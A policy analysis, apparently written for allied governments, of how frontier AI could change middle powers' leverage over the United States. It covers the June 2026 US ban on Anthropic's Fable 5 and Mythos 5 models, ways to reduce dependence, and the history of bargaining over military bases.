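The United States produces more than half of world output only when its allies are included, so for now it would need their help to use this kind of growth against its rivals. If it passed half on its own, it would no longer need them for this purpose. Forethought notes that if 51 of 100 equal players can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to their partners. It doubts that this fear would stop a bloc whose members share an ideology or have made binding promises to each other. But a small ally has more reason than its patron to worry about being left behind later.

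No country makes everything it needs. Forethought imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. If the United States started with more than half of world output, it would still have more than half, and it could recover quickly if growth was very fast. This assumes that every country loses the same proportion of its output. The American share would fall if the United States lost access to machines it could not make while its former partners could still trade with each other.

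Forethought takes most seriously the objection that technology spreads. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. AI would also be most productive when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. In one of Forethought's examples, American AI instructs German workers in existing German factories. The German owners might keep most of the gain if several AI companies compete for the business, but a single AI company could charge a monopoly price and take most of it. Either way, the factories and the experience of running them would be in Germany.

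To prevent this, Washington would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. Forethought thinks that would take a large, coordinated effort, and that American allies would probably be inside the protected group. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects copying to become much harder, because once AI systems do the research, no human employees would know the secrets and no human spies could join the team. That would stop some leaks, but a customer could still take a robot apart to learn how it works.

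The growth itself is also uncertain. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but it still concluded that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted. A 99 per cent American share would require explosive growth, an American lead of more than half, and a government willing and able to keep its technology at home. An ally should prepare for that possibility but should not bargain today as though it had already happened.

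### The speed of progress and the gap between models

Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that middle powers should choose a strategy based on how fast the best AI improves and on the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. These two variables give four scenarios rather than a single forecast.

In Chokepoint World, AI progresses fast and the gap between the leader and everyone else is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot copy, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and China falls further behind. The United States then has the means and the motive to restrict access, as it briefly did in June 2026. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise some middle powers to find a place in the AI supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. Chokepoint World is the scenario closest to Forethought's,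 and the one in which a patron could replace allies' contributions fastest.

The names of the other three scenarios suggest how they would work. In Transform or Die, progress is fast but cheap models stay close to the best, so most countries can get powerful AI, and those that reorganise slowly fall behind. In Tiered Access, progress is slow and the gap between cheap models and the best is large, so the patron can ration its best models among its partners, who have time to bargain for a better place. In Adopt for Advantage, progress is slow and the gap is small, so the advantage goes to whoever uses ordinary models well. An ally's leverage would probably change least in this last case, because its patron would have few tools that the ally lacked.

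Evidence from late 2026 shows fast progress but is mixed on the size of the gap between the leading models and the rest. Brookings describes Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as close to the frontier and very cheap. Yet the American government thought its best models important enough to restrict. The gap may therefore be small for a business but large for an intelligence agency. Winter-Levy and colleagues also warn that the world may move from one scenario to another.

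AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes between AI's military and economic value. If AI's main strategic value is military, a great power can keep its systems largely to itself. If the value comes mainly from economic growth, a lead is useful only when the technology spreads through the economy, and ideally through allied economies too. A patron that needs its allies to use its AI has a reason to keep them prosperous.

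Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation, so the next task is to make testing faster. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

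If institutions adopt AI slowly, allies have more time than the benchmarks suggest. An army that replaces an allied brigade with machines has to buy them, train people to use them and rewrite its plans. But a patron can dispense with an ally once a few agencies adopt the right systems, even if the rest of its society changes slowly, and fear of a rival can hurry those agencies. Slow adoption would therefore protect the leverage an ally gets from its markets and industry better than the leverage it gets from its intelligence analysts.

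The disagreement is partly about when superintelligence will arrive. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, writes that it could arrive in three to five years if models keep improving predictably with size, data and computing power, as many leaders of AI companies believe. He adds that this is not certain and that other researchers are more sceptical. Negotiating a treaty or building a factory can easily take that long, so a ministry cannot wait to see who is right before it acts.

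### What rivalry with China adds

Forethought's advice to middle powers rests on the claim that the United States needs them to beat China. Forethought thinks it is unclear which country would develop superintelligence first or win the industrial expansion that followed. China's strength in robots makes allied manufacturing more valuable to Washington, and allied output helps keep the American side's share of the world economy above half. The indirect dependence that Snyder described also gives Washington a reason to keep allies that add little.

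Middle powers could waste this advantage. Leicht worries that they will become "sufficiently useless allies" by concentrating on their own models or closing their markets, instead of building industries American AI needs. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, replies that tying European industry to American AI companies would lead to further capture. Both concerns are reasonable. Supplying something the patron needs gives an ally leverage only if it doesn't become more dependent in the process. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends specialising in one part of the supply chain, but recognises that a junior partner is exposed if the superpower's priorities change.

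A decisive American victory would remove much of the reason to keep allies. Washington would no longer need their factories to stay ahead, and China would gain little from winning them over. The end of the Cold War is only a partial guide, because the United States had no machines then that could do its allies' work. If China won instead, the United States would need its allies more than before but could offer them less protection. Some allies would probably try to make terms with Beijing.

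A real settlement between Washington and Beijing could also weaken allies, even if AI had replaced none of their contributions, because each side would worry less about losing partners to the other. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), called the summit "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling", since it produced no significant agreement.

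It may not be obvious when either superpower has won the AI race. AI Frontiers observes that neither has clearly defined winning, partly because each is internally divided over what it would mean. A lead could also prove as temporary as the early American lead in nuclear weapons. An ally should therefore watch whether its patron still acts as if China could catch up.

### Signs that an ally is becoming dispensable

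The time a patron needs to build a substitute itself gives the ally leverage. The invented base from earlier is worth 10 a year to the patron and costs 2 a year. Suppose a substitute would cost 3 a year to run but take four years to build. If the ally closed the base today, the patron would lose 40 over those four years and then pay 3 a year. The total over ten years would be 58, or 5.8 a year, nearly twice the substitute's running cost.

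Even if a substitute cost only 1 a year to run, which is less than the ally costs, the patron's average cost would be 4.6 a year if it started building only after the ally refused. In that case the ally is replaceable with delay. But if the patron builds the substitute while the base is still open, there is no delay and the ally becomes dispensable.

The following signs would help a ministry judge how far AI replaces what its country contributes. They are inferred from the cases and arguments above, and an ally may be in different columns for different contributions.

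| Contribution | Needed | Replaceable with delay | Dispensable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | The patron's war plans depend on allied units | The patron buys machines for the same tasks but keeps the units in its plans | Exercises succeed without the units, and the patron stops asking for them |
| Intelligence | The patron asks for access that it has nowhere else | New sensors or hacking tools cover part of the same ground | The patron lets sharing lapse and sees no loss |
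| Industry | A stoppage would halt the patron's production | The patron subsidises its own plants but still imports machines and parts | Domestic plants run at full scale without allied inputs |
| Research | The patron recruits allied scientists and uses their laboratories | AI does the analysis, while experiments still take place abroad | AI and domestic laboratories do both |
| Markets | The patron's companies need foreign sales to pay for expansion | Domestic sales grow much faster than foreign ones | The companies accept the loss of the market without lobbying against it |
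| Capital | The companies offer terms to attract allied investors | They can fund most projects from profits | They refuse allied money if it comes with conditions |

A patron's budgets, exercises and construction are better evidence of its need for an ally than its speeches, because a patron that wants better terms has good reason to sound indifferent. Complaints about an ally's defence spending are harder to read. The patron may want the ally's help, or it may want the ally to manage alone so that the patron can leave. If the complaints stop, the ally should check whether its forces are still in the patron's war plans before concluding that the patron is satisfied.

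## Counting what the patron can withhold

A patron that still needs an ally's base or factories may nonetheless have more leverage than the ally, because the ally needs things from the patron too. Applying Emerson's rule therefore requires counting both sides' dependence. A patron has long been able to withhold protection, intelligence, weapons, spare parts and access to its market, and it can now also withhold the best AI models.

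One new item can change the balance considerably. The invented ally from earlier receives 5 a year for its base and pays 3.5 for protection, which leaves it 1.5 ahead. Suppose it comes to rely on an AI model that is worth 4 a year to it and costs the patron 1 to supply. If the two split the gain evenly, the price is 2.5, and the ally now owes the patron 1 a year on balance. The ally is better off with the model than without it, and its base is as useful as before. But it has to pay the extra 2.5 a year, and the patron may prefer to collect it in policy concessions.

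### The ban of June 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company kept it from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access to repair important code before attackers had similar tools. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company let in about 150 more on 2 June. The new organisations came from about 15 countries, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency also negotiated access in early June.

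On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company by letter to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, "within hours" according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The company's older models kept running.

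Allies got no special treatment. Britain lost access along with everyone else, even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption, but Washington had refused by the time he met Trump at the G7 summit in Evian, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An American official called exempting any country, even a G7 ally, "completely illogical" in a New York Post story that appears in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). Diplomats kept trying, and on 16 June several delegates talked to Lutnick about a scheme that would let a few "trusted partners" regain access, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

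Lutnick used the same phrase in a second letter, on 26 June, but the partners that regained Mythos 5 were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, less than three weeks after the shutdown, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the American organisations approved on 26 June had Mythos 5 back, and that the company was still working with the government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad. Allies had therefore regained the public model but not the one they most wanted for defending their networks.

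### The power Washington kept

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the Commerce Department's controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for its present and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

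Washington can also limit who gets a model without a formal order, so an ally that looks only at export regulations will underestimate what its patron can withhold. Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 after the legal ban had ended, because the company was settling with the government who should get it. OpenAI received no such order, but on 26 June it released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary scheme under which companies show their strongest models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

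The legal power is less secure than the informal one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order. A court could narrow the power, but Congress could give it a firmer legal basis. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. According to NCUSCR, an American organisation concerned with relations with China, lawmakers and regulators were still considering limits on foreign use after the June controls ended.

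NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the ban ended. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trump would arrive with unusual leverage because the United States decided which allies could use the best models. But the subject was barely on the official agenda. *The Ankara Summit* (Kacprzyk, 2026) reports that the leaders spent most of their time on progress since the previous year's summit. If anyone traded access for concessions, they did so in private.

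Later releases have also paired a widely available model with a restricted one. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic has since made Fable 5.2 generally available. The June ban was a short interruption for ordinary businesses in allied countries, but allied security agencies still depend on a partner list that Washington can influence.

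### Why the ban ended

An ally would like to know whether its protests helped end the shutdown, since that would tell it how much leverage it had. But it could also have ended because Anthropic struck a deal, because Anthropic fixed the problem, or because the shutdown was hurting too many Americans.

The official explanation involves both negotiation and technical fixes. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the first talks between Anthropic and the government ended without a result on 15 June, but that daily talks followed. The company promised officials earlier access to its models, staff to work with government testers and a share of its computing power. It also trained a new filter against the weakness that had alarmed the government. Anthropic says the filter blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and government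 researchers who tested the safeguards found them extraordinarily strong.

It is harder to say that the repair was decisive. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could do everything the reported technique had got Fable to do. If so, the filter removed little danger, and its main use may have been to give officials a reason to back down. The government's side thought the danger was serious. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who described the weakness as allowing the "operability of a cyber weapon". Since the filter and the promises formed one settlement, outsiders can't tell which the government cared about more.

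American users and companies had reason to complain. DW reported that more than 170 technology executives had published an open letter warning that the ban took strong tools away from cybersecurity defenders. Members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June to ask what legal authority it had. Rozenshtein also thought the government wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, which fits this explanation.

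Allied protest is the explanation with the weakest evidence. Washington turned down the British request outright and kept foreign partners waiting even after it lifted the controls. The protests may still have added to worries about lost exports, and the "trusted partners" idea that diplomats raised in Evian may have influenced the letter ten days later. But no public evidence shows that an ally changed the decision by offering or threatening anything.

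An ally would be unwise to assume that another ban would end in three weeks. American users lost access in June only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. If it had been able to, Americans would have kept both models, and there would have been much less domestic pressure to lift the ban. The letter of 26 June already allowed access by a list of named organisations, which avoids the need to distinguish Americans from foreigners.

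Christakis rightly argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Washington was not aiming a "kill switch" at the Europeans or its other allies, whatever the merits of the ban as an answer to a security problem. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the ban. This would not have comforted allies. An ally can at least consider giving way when a patron cuts off access to put pressure on it, but London and Brussels could have conceded little to end a quarrel between Washington and an American company.

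### How access differs from weapons and software

Allies have lost access to a patron's technology before, as Britain did when the United States ended nuclear cooperation in 1946, but they usually kept what they already had. A country under an arms embargo can keep flying its aircraft until it runs short of spare parts, and a company whose software supplier stops selling to it can often keep using the installed copy. A frontier model, by contrast, runs on the supplier's computers, so the user has nothing left once the supplier turns it off. Intelligence sharing is the closest older parallel. When the United States suspended it with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025, the effect was immediate.

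Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, point out that an ordinary supplier contract gives little protection, because the supplier is obeying an order rather than failing, and it cannot fix the problem for the customer. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and even afterwards it could deny the service in a crisis. That possibility persuaded Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Galileo was expensive but within Europe's means, whereas few allies could build a frontier model. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for such models and produce all 50 of the top-ranked ones.

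A ban can also leave an ally worse off than if nobody had the technology. Attackers may get similar abilities by stealing accounts, misusing commercial services or running open models, while the ally's defenders obey the ban. The ally's loss depends on what its enemies can use as well as on what it has given up.

In *Cut Off*, written before the June ban, Leicht rejects the common comparison between frontier AI and office software because each extra user of a frontier model takes up chips that could serve somebody else. Leading AI companies have repeatedly run short of computing power. Microsoft, by contrast, could supply another country at little extra cost, so a large market was always worth having. A country that is only one more paying customer therefore has less bargaining power with an AI company than it would have had with a software company.

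Finally, a patron can trade access for something unrelated. Leicht says the Trump administration usually uses American leverage "as a bundle", for instance by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade. Woodward and Rogoyski expect states to face conditions such as limits on their technology links with China, and note that the United Arab Emirates has already accepted such terms in its AI partnership with the United States.

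Washington does not appear to have asked any ally for a concession in return for Mythos in June, but some allies seem to expect such a demand. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports a European Commission spokesman saying that the EU wants access to Mythos but that its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The previous week, while the restrictions were still in force, the EU had joined Pax Silica, an American-led scheme to secure supplies for the AI industry. Washington had wanted it to join, but the EU had not regained Mythos in return.

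### Will the best models stay scarce?

Leicht gives three reasons to expect access to the best AI to become scarce and selective. The first is security. Companies hold back models that could help people commit crimes or build weapons. They also worry about theft and about distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Leicht thinks companies can't recover their research costs if rivals can copy each model within six months, so he expects stricter checks on customers.

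The shortage of computing power is another reason. The price of any given level of AI ability falls quickly, but Leicht argues that this only makes last year's model cheap. A country whose rivals have this year's model is no better off.

Leicht's last reason is the American government. Once officials control the flow of models for security purposes, he expects them to use that control for other purposes too. He imagines a queue with American security agencies at the front, followed by trusted American companies and perhaps a few foreign ones, and then by firms that pass strict checks. Everyone else would get the model a few months later, often with limits on how they can use it.

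The events of June support much of this. Governments and companies restricted the strongest models for security reasons, and American organisations came first. The evidence on computing power is more mixed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the new model costs $8 for each million tokens (pieces of text) that a user puts in, down from $10 for Fable 5.1. A 20 per cent lower price for a better model is evidence against a worsening shortage, though it is not conclusive, because a company can also ration its models through usage limits or waiting lists. But for now a foreign business that wants a very good model can buy one.

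The main argument against Leicht's forecast is that American companies want foreign customers. Anthropic offered Mythos to organisations in allied countries before anyone forced it to, and it had filed to go public days before the ban. The government also has reasons to keep exports flowing. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, points out that the administration had made exporting American AI a priority. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, warned that customers in Europe and Asia were already looking for less erratic suppliers, including the makers of Chinese open models.

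This gives allies some indirect leverage, because a company that would lose their business has a reason to argue their case in Washington. That leverage worked poorly in June, when Anthropic had to cut off its foreign customers within hours even though it wanted to serve them. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that companies and foreign users depend on each other, but conclude that a government order can override what the companies want. Commercial interest probably protects ordinary access well, since both the companies and the government gain from it. It protects access to the most dangerous models much less, because those bring in fewer customers and worry officials more. Leicht suggests that allies strengthen the companies' interest by hosting their data centres in return for guaranteed access.

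### Cheap ways to reduce the exposure

An ally can't stop its patron from withholding a model, but it can reduce the damage. Woodward and Rogoyski, who work on cybersecurity and AI at the University of Surrey, describe measures that states without a frontier AI company could take. Their cost figures are rough, order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Measure | What the state does | Cost in US dollars | Problem it reduces |
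|---|---|---|---|
| Running models at home | Builds computing centres that run open or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions | A foreign government cuts off access |
| Control over data | Passes laws on who holds sensitive data and audits the systems that use it | Modest, mainly legal work | Foreigners can see sensitive data |
| National models | Adapts open models to its own languages and needs | Under 10 million per model | Foreign companies neglect a small market |
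| Testing and skills | Tests models independently and trains people to run them | Tens of millions a year | Officials can't judge or use what they buy |

Competing at the frontier costs far more. Woodward and Rogoyski put the price of a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, and leading companies need new clusters as the technology advances.

Some of the measures they recommend cost even less than those in the table. Essential services should use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and practise switching over. They should also keep an open model in reserve on their own machines, because a foreign government can close a download site as easily as it can cut off a service. A government can add the risk of a cut-off to its national risk register and ask for notice periods in its supplier contracts, though a notice period would not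 have helped against an order that took effect at once.

The reserve model is worth having even if nobody uses it. Suppose the invented ally has a fallback half as good as the patron's model. It would then lose 2 a year instead of 4 if it lost the patron's model. Under an even split, the price of access would fall from 2.5 to 1.5. Before paying for the fallback, the ally would break even with its patron instead of owing 1. This is Emerson's advice to find another source, which helps even if that source is worse than the original.

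In cybersecurity, though, a model half as good may not be enough. Woodward and Rogoyski think weaker models can handle much of a defender's routine work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code. But in British and American government tests in July, the best open model completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. A defender limited to the weaker model could miss flaws that a better-equipped attacker would find. For a state with little money, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend starting with basic precautions, such as installing updates and protecting passwords, because most successful attacks still exploit simple weaknesses.

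Woodward and Rogoyski use Britain to show how far these measures can take a well-resourced ally. The government has committed £2 billion to public computing, and its AI Security Institute is one of the few bodies outside the companies that can test frontier models. But Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. They conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic, because it can pay for computers, tests and skilled people but cannot secure continued access to American models on its own.

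## Bases and territory

A small ally can still offer its patron territory, because AI cannot change where islands and straits are. A host has leverage when its patron wants to use a particular place, has no good substitute and needs the host's permission. Several hosts have benefited greatly from such places since 1945, but some later lost their leverage because the patron's technology or enemies changed.

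### What hosts have gained

Portugal used American access to Lajes, an airfield in the Azores, to protect its empire. In March 1961, as revolt spread in Angola, the Kennedy administration voted against Portuguese policy at the United Nations. But American transport aircraft refuelled at Lajes when crossing the Atlantic, and the agreement covering the base expired at the end of 1962. António Salazar, Portugal's dictator, declined to renew it but let the Americans stay, which left him free to expel them at any time. By December 1962 Washington was voting against UN resolutions on Portugal's colonies. Other Cold War worries explain some of that change, but the American military chiefs had insisted that they could not do without Lajes. Portugal signed a new agreement only in 1971, in return for a package worth over $400 million, most of it export credits.

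Iceland, which has no army, used the base at Keflavik to win a fishing dispute with Britain. American aircraft there tracked Soviet submarines entering the Atlantic. When Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers in 1975 and 1976, Icelandic politicians threatened to close the base and leave NATO. Other NATO members pressed Britain to settle, and in June 1976 it accepted Iceland's 200-mile fishing limit. The law of the sea was already moving toward such limits, so Iceland might eventually have won without the base, though probably not so soon.

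Kyrgyzstan used its control of an air base to get more money from the United States. American forces bound for Afghanistan passed through Manas, an airport near the capital, for which Washington paid $17.4 million a year in rent. In February 2009 President Kurmanbek Bakiyev announced in Moscow that he would close the base, just as Russia promised him more than $2 billion in loans and aid. By June he had agreed to let the Americans stay for $60 million a year, plus tens of millions for the airport and other projects. His leverage came from Russia's competing offer and from America's greater need for the base. Uzbekistan had expelled the Americans from their other large base in Central Asia in 2005, and President Barack Obama was sending more troops to Afghanistan. As that war wound down, the base lost its purpose, and the last American forces left Manas in 2014.

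### How the same land lost its value

A patron that discovers how much it depends on a host has a reason to end that dependence. In October 1973 the United States wanted to fly weapons to Israel, and nearly all its European allies refused to help. Portugal let the aircraft use its air base at Lajes after a blunt letter from President Nixon. The US Air Force then modified its C-141 transports so that they could refuel in flight. Lajes remained useful, but longer-range aircraft needed it less, and in 2015 the Pentagon announced it would cut its staff there from about 650 to 165. The Portuguese government objected but had little leverage.

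Ethiopia's leverage over the United States came from Kagnew Station, a radio and listening post that the Americans ran at Asmara from 1953, on a high plateau near the equator where reception was unusually good. In return, Emperor Haile Selassie got most of his army's equipment, and American military aid came to roughly $280 million by 1977. In the early 1970s, satellites and a new communications station on Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean, took over much of Kagnew's work. By the time Ethiopia's new military rulers ordered the Americans out in April 1977, Washington had already cut the staff from several thousand to a few dozen and planned to close the site.

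Turkey agreed in 1959 to host 15 American Jupiter missiles, which became operational in 1961 and 1962. They stood above ground and took a long time to fuel, so a Soviet first strike could easily destroy them. Turkish officials still wanted them as proof of the American commitment. But submarines carrying Polaris missiles could do the same job from the Mediterranean, which allowed Washington to use the Jupiters as a bargaining chip with the Soviet Union. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Kennedy administration secretly promised Moscow that it would remove them, and it did so by April 1963 without telling Turkey about the bargain.

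The American base at Keflavik, in Iceland, became less useful to the United States mostly because the threat changed. Few Russian submarines came out after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the Pentagon wanted its fighters back. Iceland wanted to keep them because it had no others. In 2003 the prime minister, Davíð Oddsson, answered an American plan to withdraw the fighters by saying that the rest of the base would have to go too. This bought time while Washington still wanted the rest of the base. In March 2006 the United States announced that it would leave altogether, and it closed the base that September against Iceland's wishes. American patrol aircraft have since returned on rotation because the Russian submarines came back. A host's threat to close a base therefore works only while the patron wants to keep it, and the host may be slow to learn that the patron no longer does.

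### When hosts reopen the bargain

The political scientist Alexander Cooley, in *Base Politics* (2008), explains why some hosts keep reopening their base agreements while others leave them alone for decades. A dictator often signs for personal benefits such as cash, weapons or recognition. If the regime falls, its successors have no stake in the agreement and may win votes by attacking it, especially while courts and parliaments are too weak to enforce contracts. Cooley expects these disputes to fade once democracy is established, because parties accept agreements that went through proper institutions. Spain fits this pattern well. Francisco Franco gave the Americans bases in 1953 in exchange for aid and an end to his isolation. After his death, Spain's elected governments negotiated a smaller American presence, and a 1988 agreement removed 72 fighters from Torrejón, outside Madrid. The remaining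 bases caused little trouble for a long time.

RAND's *Access Granted* (Pettyjohn and Kavanagh, 2016) studies American access to foreign bases from 1945 to 2014. It distinguishes hosts that accept foreign forces for payment, hosts that share an enemy with the United States, and hosts whose long partnership has made the presence normal. The hosts that do it for payment are the least reliable. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh also treat permission to use a base in a war as separate from permission to have it in peacetime, since a government may host aircraft for years and still object to a particular bombing mission.

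A host can also ask too much for its bases. The Middle East Forum's *The U.S. Military Should Replace Rota with Gibraltar*, which argues for leaving Spain, cites the Philippines as a warning. In 1991 Manila wanted far more for Subic Bay naval base than the $203 million a year Washington offered. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and a volcano had just buried the nearby Clark air base in ash. The Philippine Senate rejected the treaty by 12 votes to 11, and the Americans left the next year. Some of the senators wanted them gone for reasons of sovereignty, so price was not the only issue. But in 2014 Manila, alarmed by China, signed an agreement to let American forces use Philippine bases again.

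### Refusing access without stopping the war

Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States wanted to send about 62,000 troops through Turkey to open a northern front. It offered $6 billion in grants, part of which Turkey could convert into much larger loans. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, with 19 abstentions. The motion failed by three votes because it needed a majority of the members present.

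The invasion of Iraq began on 20 March 2003 despite Turkey's refusal to host US ground troops. Ships carrying the 4th Infantry Division's equipment, which had been waiting off the Turkish coast, sailed through the Suez Canal to Kuwait, and US paratroopers based in Italy landed in northern Iraq. The refusal made the war more awkward to fight, and Turkey lost the $6 billion the United States had offered. It got a smaller offer later, after opening its airspace. A host's refusal can deny the patron its preferred plan, but how much the host can expect in return for agreeing depends on how good the patron's second-best plan is.

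### Spain and the war against Iran

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, Pedro Sánchez's government refused to let American forces launch missions from Spain's naval base at Rota, near Cádiz, or its air base at Morón, near Seville. Americans have used both bases since 1953, but the bases remain under Spanish command. Spain said it refused because the UN Charter did not cover the strikes, according to *Trump threatens Spain with trade war after it refuses to roll over* (Hussein and Naishadham, 2026). In *Spain's 'no' to Trump protects Spanish sovereignty and NATO*, López Plana (2026) defended the refusal as the difference between being an ally and serving a foreign power.

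The military effect was small. Within days the Americans moved their 15 refuelling aircraft to Germany and France, according to Defence Blog's *US invests $400M at Morón base despite Spain’s combat operations ban*. On 3 March Trump announced that he would cut off all trade with Spain. He said American forces could use the bases regardless and nobody would stop them. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, sat beside him and said nothing (Chatham House, *Sánchez’s principled stand against Trump matters. So does Merz’s silence*, 2026). The European Commission was more helpful, and its spokesman promised "full solidarity" and action through the common trade policy if necessary (Fortune, 2026).

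Spain went further on 30 March and closed its airspace to American flights involved in the war. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, replied, more plainly than most American officials have, that NATO was useful to Washington because it let American forces operate from places where they would otherwise have no bases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him complaining of allies "denying us basing rights when we need them" while expecting protection.

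Among other allies, Italy raised legal objections and Britain hesitated before confirming that American forces could use its bases, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Al-Monitor (2026) lists accusations that some allies had refused American warplanes the use of bases and airspace, or had granted it too slowly. Allies that refused to help attack Iran could still help in other ways. At the Ankara summit in July, the Turkish president thanked Spain, Italy, Germany and the United States for helping to defend Turkey's skies during the war, DW reported.

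Washington's first organised response was a review of its forces in Europe. On 18 June, Pete Hegseth told NATO defence ministers that "too many of our allies said no" and called their conduct shameful (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The review was to last up to six months. According to the official account from Joint Base San Antonio, one of its aims was to make American access, basing and overflight "clearly delineated and assured".

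On 8 July, at the Ankara summit, Trump ordered his treasury secretary to end all trade with Spain. He was angry about the bases and also about Spain's refusal to commit to spending 5 per cent of GDP on defence. It was the second such order, and the first had changed nothing. This one faced several obstacles:

- **Law.** The president can block trade under emergency powers only if he declares an unusual threat to the United States. A law professor quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Can U.S. President Donald Trump ‘cut off all trade’ with Spain?* (2026) found it hard to see how a quarrel about defence spending would qualify.
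- **The European Union.** Spain trades as part of a bloc, so Washington cannot negotiate with it separately.
- **American exporters.** Trade between the two countries came to $75 billion in 2025, and the United States ran a surplus of $3 billion. Spain is the fifth-largest buyer of American crude oil, according to S&P Global's *Trump threatens to cut trade ties with key energy buyer Spain* (2026). Spain was exposed too, since it got 46 per cent of its liquefied natural gas from the United States.

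Trump softened within hours. On the flight home he told reporters that Spain had come "back all the way" and had honoured a request for payments. Sánchez's spokesperson took this to mean that Spain was meeting NATO's old target of 2 per cent of GDP, which it had already planned to do. Laing and Latona's Reuters report of the exchange also quotes an American official who said agencies would still offer Trump a "menu" of Spanish products to embargo. Spanish officials compared the dispute to a staged fight. Calvo and Muñoz (2026), in *Mucho ruido y poco impacto*, reviewed Trump's threats against Spain since January 2025 and concluded that they had so far made more noise than damage.

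The American presence in Spain meanwhile grew. On 15 October a sixth destroyer, the USS *John Basilone*, arrived at Rota. *USS John Basilone arrives in Cadiz* (Landeta, 2026) counts about 6,000 American personnel, contractors and relatives there. The arrival completed a 2022 deal, so it was not a reward or a change in policy. Building contracts for Morón, awarded in June, have a ceiling of $400 million for work up to 2036, but the notice in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above* shows that the Air Force committed only $35,000 at the time. Still, a government about to leave Spain would have been more likely to cancel both the deployment and the contracts.

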